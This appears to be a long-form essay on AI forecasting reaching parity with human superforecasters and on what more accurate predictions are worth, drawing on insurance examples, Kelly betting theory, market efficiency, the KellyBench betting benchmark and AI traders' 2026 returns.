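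On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. Part of the dispute is over credit. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested the system may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

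In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem. The low forecast looks inaccurate, though a question that required the official prize could still resolve "no".

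A single miss proves little, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. A forecaster who gave 5% to an event that happened loses 4.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who said 50%. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a fault, but they aren't independent. Anyone who misjudged the overall speed of AI progress after 2022 would have been wrong about many milestones at once.

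One explanation is that good forecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when a field is accelerating. Telling a system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say the system then raises its probabilities on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

### How close is parity to the maximum?

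Parity with the best human forecasters, like any plateau in accuracy, sets only a lower bound on how predictable events are. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.039 on market questions is close to the perfect score of 0, but nobody knows how much irreducible uncertainty those questions contain, so most of the remaining error could still be avoidable.

AI systems and humans may have reached similar scores because they have the same weaknesses. Both use the same news and markets, and AI systems learned to reason largely from human writing. Some of the AI systems' faults are easy to fix, such as failing to read certain web pages, so their scores should improve further.

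FutureEval's data could provide a more direct test. Suppose the bot team and the Pro team have equal Brier scores, but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. By the formula for averaging forecasts, the midpoint between them would score better than either team by $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If both teams had the same information, each would have at least that much avoidable loss. The teams seem to disagree often. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' total score was almost as good because many of their wins were by larger margins.

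## What would more accurate predictions be worth?

Whether a 0.01 improvement in Brier score is worth paying for depends on how people use the forecasts. DragonGod argues in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* that in many domains, each further step in accuracy is worth exponentially less than the one before. If the ensemble hypothesis is right, an improvement in one domain also doesn't carry over to others, so DragonGod expects that superprediction would not repay its cost and that investors would do better to spend the money on something else, such as more energy.

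DragonGod makes this claim about people who profit from forecasts by betting at the odds they believe or doing something similar, such as selling insurance. DragonGod had not yet published the supporting analysis when the post was written, but a simple insurance example shows how an exponential fall could arise.

### Counting in nines

Suppose a policy costs \$100,000 and pays out \$1 million, and one applicant in ten will make a claim. An insurer that accepts everyone breaks even. Now suppose the insurer has a predictor that says whether each applicant will claim, and is wrong about a share $e$ of those who will and the same share of those who won't. If the insurer accepts only the applicants the predictor clears, its average profit per applicant is

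$$0.9(1-e) \times \$100{,}000 \;-\; 0.1e \times \$900{,}000 \;=\; \$90{,}000\,(1-2e).$$

| Accuracy | Profit per applicant | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | \$72,000 | |
| 99% | \$88,200 | \$16,200 |
| 99.9% | \$89,820 | \$1,620 |
| 99.99% | \$89,982 | \$162 |

Each extra nine of accuracy is worth a tenth as much as the last, as DragonGod claims. But each percentage point of error the insurer removes is worth the same \$1,800. The returns fall exponentially only because the table measures accuracy in tenfold cuts to the error rate. This measure is right if each cut costs about the same, so the claim depends on the cost of accuracy as well as its value.

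Exponentially shrinking gains also add up to a finite total, but that total can be large. With a million applicants, perfect prediction would be worth \$90 billion. So the total being finite is not a reason to expect little from further investment, although DragonGod takes it as one. But because the gains shrink, a developer who cares about profit will stop improving the predictor when the next nine of accuracy costs more than it earns, which will usually be short of the maximum.

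DragonGod lists exceptions to diminishing returns. In contests where the winner takes most of the prize, a little more accuracy can be worth a great deal because it can turn second place into first. Prediction is also only one part of intelligence, and the returns to other parts may not fall in the same way.

In a later thread, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, DragonGod adds that returns seem to grow when accuracy starts below 50%, for example when it rises from 6.25% to 12.5% and then to 25%. These steps aren't really comparable with the nines, because they double the chance of being right, while each nine divides the chance of being wrong by ten. A reply in the thread gives a better counterexample, a plan with many steps that all have to be right. A planner with 99% accuracy per step can take 10 steps before the chance of an error exceeds 10%, and one with 99.9% accuracy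 can take 105. Each nine makes the longest reliable plan about ten times longer, so returns don't diminish if longer plans are worth proportionally more. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can correct them along the way, as a good pinball player can.

### How fast can a bettor's money grow?

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what accuracy is worth to someone who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. He imagined a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games before the betting closes. If the wire is right 60% of the time and the bets are at even odds, betting everything on each game gives the highest average wealth, about 6.2 times the original stake after ten games. But the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times the stake, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

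Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction of his money, chosen to maximize the expected *logarithm* of his wealth. In the long run, he is certain to get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction. With this wire, the best fraction is 20%.

As before, let $q$ be the true probability of an event and $p$ the bettor's forecast. Let $m$ be the market's probability, so that a ticket paying \$1 if the event happens costs $m$ dollars, and a ticket paying \$1 if it doesn't costs $1-m$. The bettor spends a fraction $b$ of her money on the first kind of ticket and the rest on the second. (Splitting the money in the ratio $m$ to $1-m$ gets it all back whatever happens, so she can still hold money in reserve.) If the event happens, her wealth is multiplied by $b/m$, and otherwise by $(1-b)/(1-m)$. The choice of $b$ that maximizes her expected log wealth is her own forecast, $b = p$, for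 the same reason that honesty gives the best expected log loss. Her wealth then grows at an average rate, in bits per bet, of

$$G = q\log_2\frac{p}{m} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-m}.$$

Adding and subtracting the entropy splits this into two divergences:

$$G = \underbrace{D(q\,\|\,m)}_{\text{market's avoidable loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{D(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{bettor's avoidable loss}}.$$

The entropy cancels because it is part of every forecaster's expected log loss. The bettor's expected growth rate is therefore the market's expected log loss minus her own, and each bit of growth doubles her money. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes this rate as the difference between their log scores.

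If the market price implies a 50% chance and the bettor correctly estimates 60%, her money grows by 0.029 bits per bet and doubles in about 34 bets. If she correctly estimates 55%, her edge is half as large, but her money grows only about a quarter as fast, at 0.007 bits per bet, and takes about 138 bets to double.

The bettor's growth rate rises one for one with improvements in her log loss, so on this scale returns don't diminish as she becomes more accurate, until her avoidable loss reaches zero and no further gain is possible. Even a superpredictor can't achieve a growth rate higher than the market's own avoidable loss, so it would earn nothing from a market with perfect prices.

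### The price of a bit

Private information is valuable because it reduces the uncertainty left in the market's odds. Kelly proved that when the odds are fair given what everyone knows, the best growth rate equals the *mutual information* between the private evidence and the outcome, which is the average amount by which the evidence reduces the outcome's entropy. Suppose a bookmaker in the rainy town offers even odds on rain every day. The barometer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so someone who bets with it can grow their money by 0.28 bits a day, doubling it about every 3.6 days. If the odds are unfair, the gambler can profit from that too, and the barometer still adds 0.28 bits a day.

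*A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (Barron and Cover, 1988) extended this result to stock markets, where each bit of information at most doubles an investor's wealth. It also showed that investing on a wrong belief about the market reduces growth by at most the divergence between the truth and that belief.

The table shows how growth depends on the quality of the evidence. The market gives every question a 50% chance of "yes", and the bettor can correctly sort the questions into two equal groups, one with odds in favor of "yes" and the other with the same odds against it.

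| Odds in each group | Probability of the likelier answer | Growth (bits per bet) | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 to 1 | 89% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 32 to 1 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 64 to 1 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.08 |

Each doubling of the odds is worth more than the last until about 8 to 1, and less after that. DragonGod's exponential fall describes the bottom of the table, where the bettor is already close to certain, but not the top, where forecasters of wars and elections probably are. Scott Alexander's lowest estimate of AI's possible advantage over market prices is equivalent to sorting such questions into those with a 64% chance and those with a 36% chance. Even that advantage would double a bettor's money about every 17 bets.

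### Small edges are easy to lose

A bettor can be right that the market's price is too low and still lose money. Suppose the market's price implies a 50% chance, the true chance is 55% and she estimates 60%. Her estimate is about as far from the truth as the market's, so the growth rate of her wealth is almost exactly zero. If she estimates 65%, she bets so much that her wealth halves about every 43 bets.

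Random errors do similar damage. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a formula for the expected growth of a bettor's money when the bettor's estimate of a small edge is off by a random amount. When the typical error is as large as the edge, the bettor gets only about a quarter of the growth that an exact estimate would bring.

Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, dealt with this by combining his model's probabilities with the public's and staking less than Kelly's formula recommends. The bettor who says 60% would get exactly the right answer, 55%, by moving halfway toward the market's 50%.

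Accuracy matters less under other betting strategies. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) argues that a trader can profit with a model less accurate than the market's. For example, the bettor who says 65% would make 10 cents a bet on average if she always staked \$1 instead of a share of her wealth, because she would only need to know which side to take. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet \$1 a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, so any accuracy beyond what he needs to identify that bet earns him nothing.

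Fees can wipe out a small edge. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5.3%. On a bet with two equally likely outcomes, that margin would raise the price of each \$1 ticket from 50 cents to almost 53. Knowing that the true probability is 52% would then be worth nothing. A bettor who knew that it was 55% would need about 625 bets to double their money, instead of 138 without the margin.

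The models received decades of match results, detailed player statistics and a computer for building forecasting models. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Several models went broke in some runs, and only 3 of the 25 runs ended with a profit. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 research papers on sports prediction didn't help.

The test was hard because the odds came from just before kickoff, when they reflect the latest news. One season is also a small sample, and newer models might do better. But the rules required only one bet per matchday, of as little as a penny. A model with no edge could have kept almost all its money by betting the minimum, so the heavy losses reflect the models' poor judgment of their own accuracy as well as poor forecasts.

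### Rivals

A reader replied to DragonGod that a bettor's profit depends on the difference in ability between the bettor and the people on the other side. The reader expected returns to follow an S-shaped curve, rising fastest around the point where a forecaster catches up with its rivals and flattening once it is far ahead. Kelly's formula gives a similar shape, though in the table above the steepest part comes somewhat after the forecaster has caught up. DragonGod had written in the post that when several agents compete, nobody can work out the returns to an ability without knowing how much of it the others have.

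Competition should therefore erode the profits from accuracy, but it can't remove them completely. Grossman and Stiglitz explain in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, people who paid for research would earn nothing from it and would stop. Nobody would then correct the prices when circumstances changed. So prices must contain enough error to compensate the people who look for it.

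Suppose good research on a market costs \$10,000 a year. Traders will keep entering until each earns about \$10,000 a year from the remaining pricing errors. If AI cuts the cost to \$100, more traders will enter, and the errors will shrink until each trader earns about \$100 from them. Something like this may be starting. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over \$10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

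Accurate predictions could be valuable even if traders made little profit from them. If every trader used a superpredictor, none would beat the others, but anyone could read nearly perfect forecasts from market prices for free.

### What AI traders earned in 2026

One of the developers behind Preseen turned \$35 into \$1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The money doubled about 16 times, which would take about 540 bets, one after another, at an average edge of 0.029 bits per bet. That is plausible for an AI that can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

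Luck is a less likely explanation, but a possible one. At fair prices, a strategy has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying money 55,000 times, because a higher chance would make the bets profitable on average. If a million people without skill had gambled for a gain that large, up to about 18 of them would have succeeded on average. Far fewer people probably tried, so he very likely has some skill. But he attracted attention because he won, so his return probably exaggerates his skill.

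He also can't repeat the 55,000-fold gain, which would take him to about \$108 billion. When Alexander asked whether he could, he said that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that people with similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest. Kelly's formula assumes that the bettor can place bets of any size without moving the price, and that assumption fails long before the bettor has billions.

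FutureSearch's results are more modest. In July 2026 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported the company's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and its rival Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed the claim but noted that the stock-market result could be luck. In September, Hindustan Times reported that the company's \$100,000 portfolio on Kalshi had grown by 6% since June. A gain of that size is hard to interpret without knowing how many bets the company made. Someone who split \$100,000 equally among 100 coin tosses at even odds would gain 6% or more about three times in ten.

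Companies that sell forecasts have an incentive to publicize their gains, and traders who lose money rarely talk to the press. *KellyBench* reports less favorable results for AI partly because Grady and colleagues counted every run. Someone who heard only about the three profitable runs would have concluded that language models could beat the bookmakers.

### When a better forecast changes nothing

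Bettors can adjust their stakes to any probability, so every improvement in a forecast helps them somewhat. Most other decisions are between a few options, and a better forecast is worth nothing unless it changes the choice.

Suppose a town can put up flood barriers each spring for \$1 million, and a flood without them costs \$10 million. It should put them up whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. Floods happen in 5% of years, and forecasting one doesn't change its chance of happening, as it can with a bank run. The table compares four perfectly calibrated forecasters.

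| Forecasts | Years with barriers | Average yearly cost | Value of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | None | \$500,000 | 0 |
| 2% or 8%, equally often | None | \$500,000 | 0 |
| 17% in a quarter of years, otherwise 1% | 25% | \$325,000 | \$175,000 |
| Always 0 or 100% | 5% | \$50,000 | \$450,000 |

The forecaster who says 2% or 8% is more accurate than the one who always says 5%, but the town leaves the barriers in storage either way. The forecaster who sometimes says 17% has a Brier score only about a tenth lower than the constant forecaster's, yet provides almost two fifths of the value of perfect foresight. In a neighboring town where barriers cost half as much, the threshold for putting them up would be 5%, and the forecasts of 2% and 8% would save \$150,000 a year.
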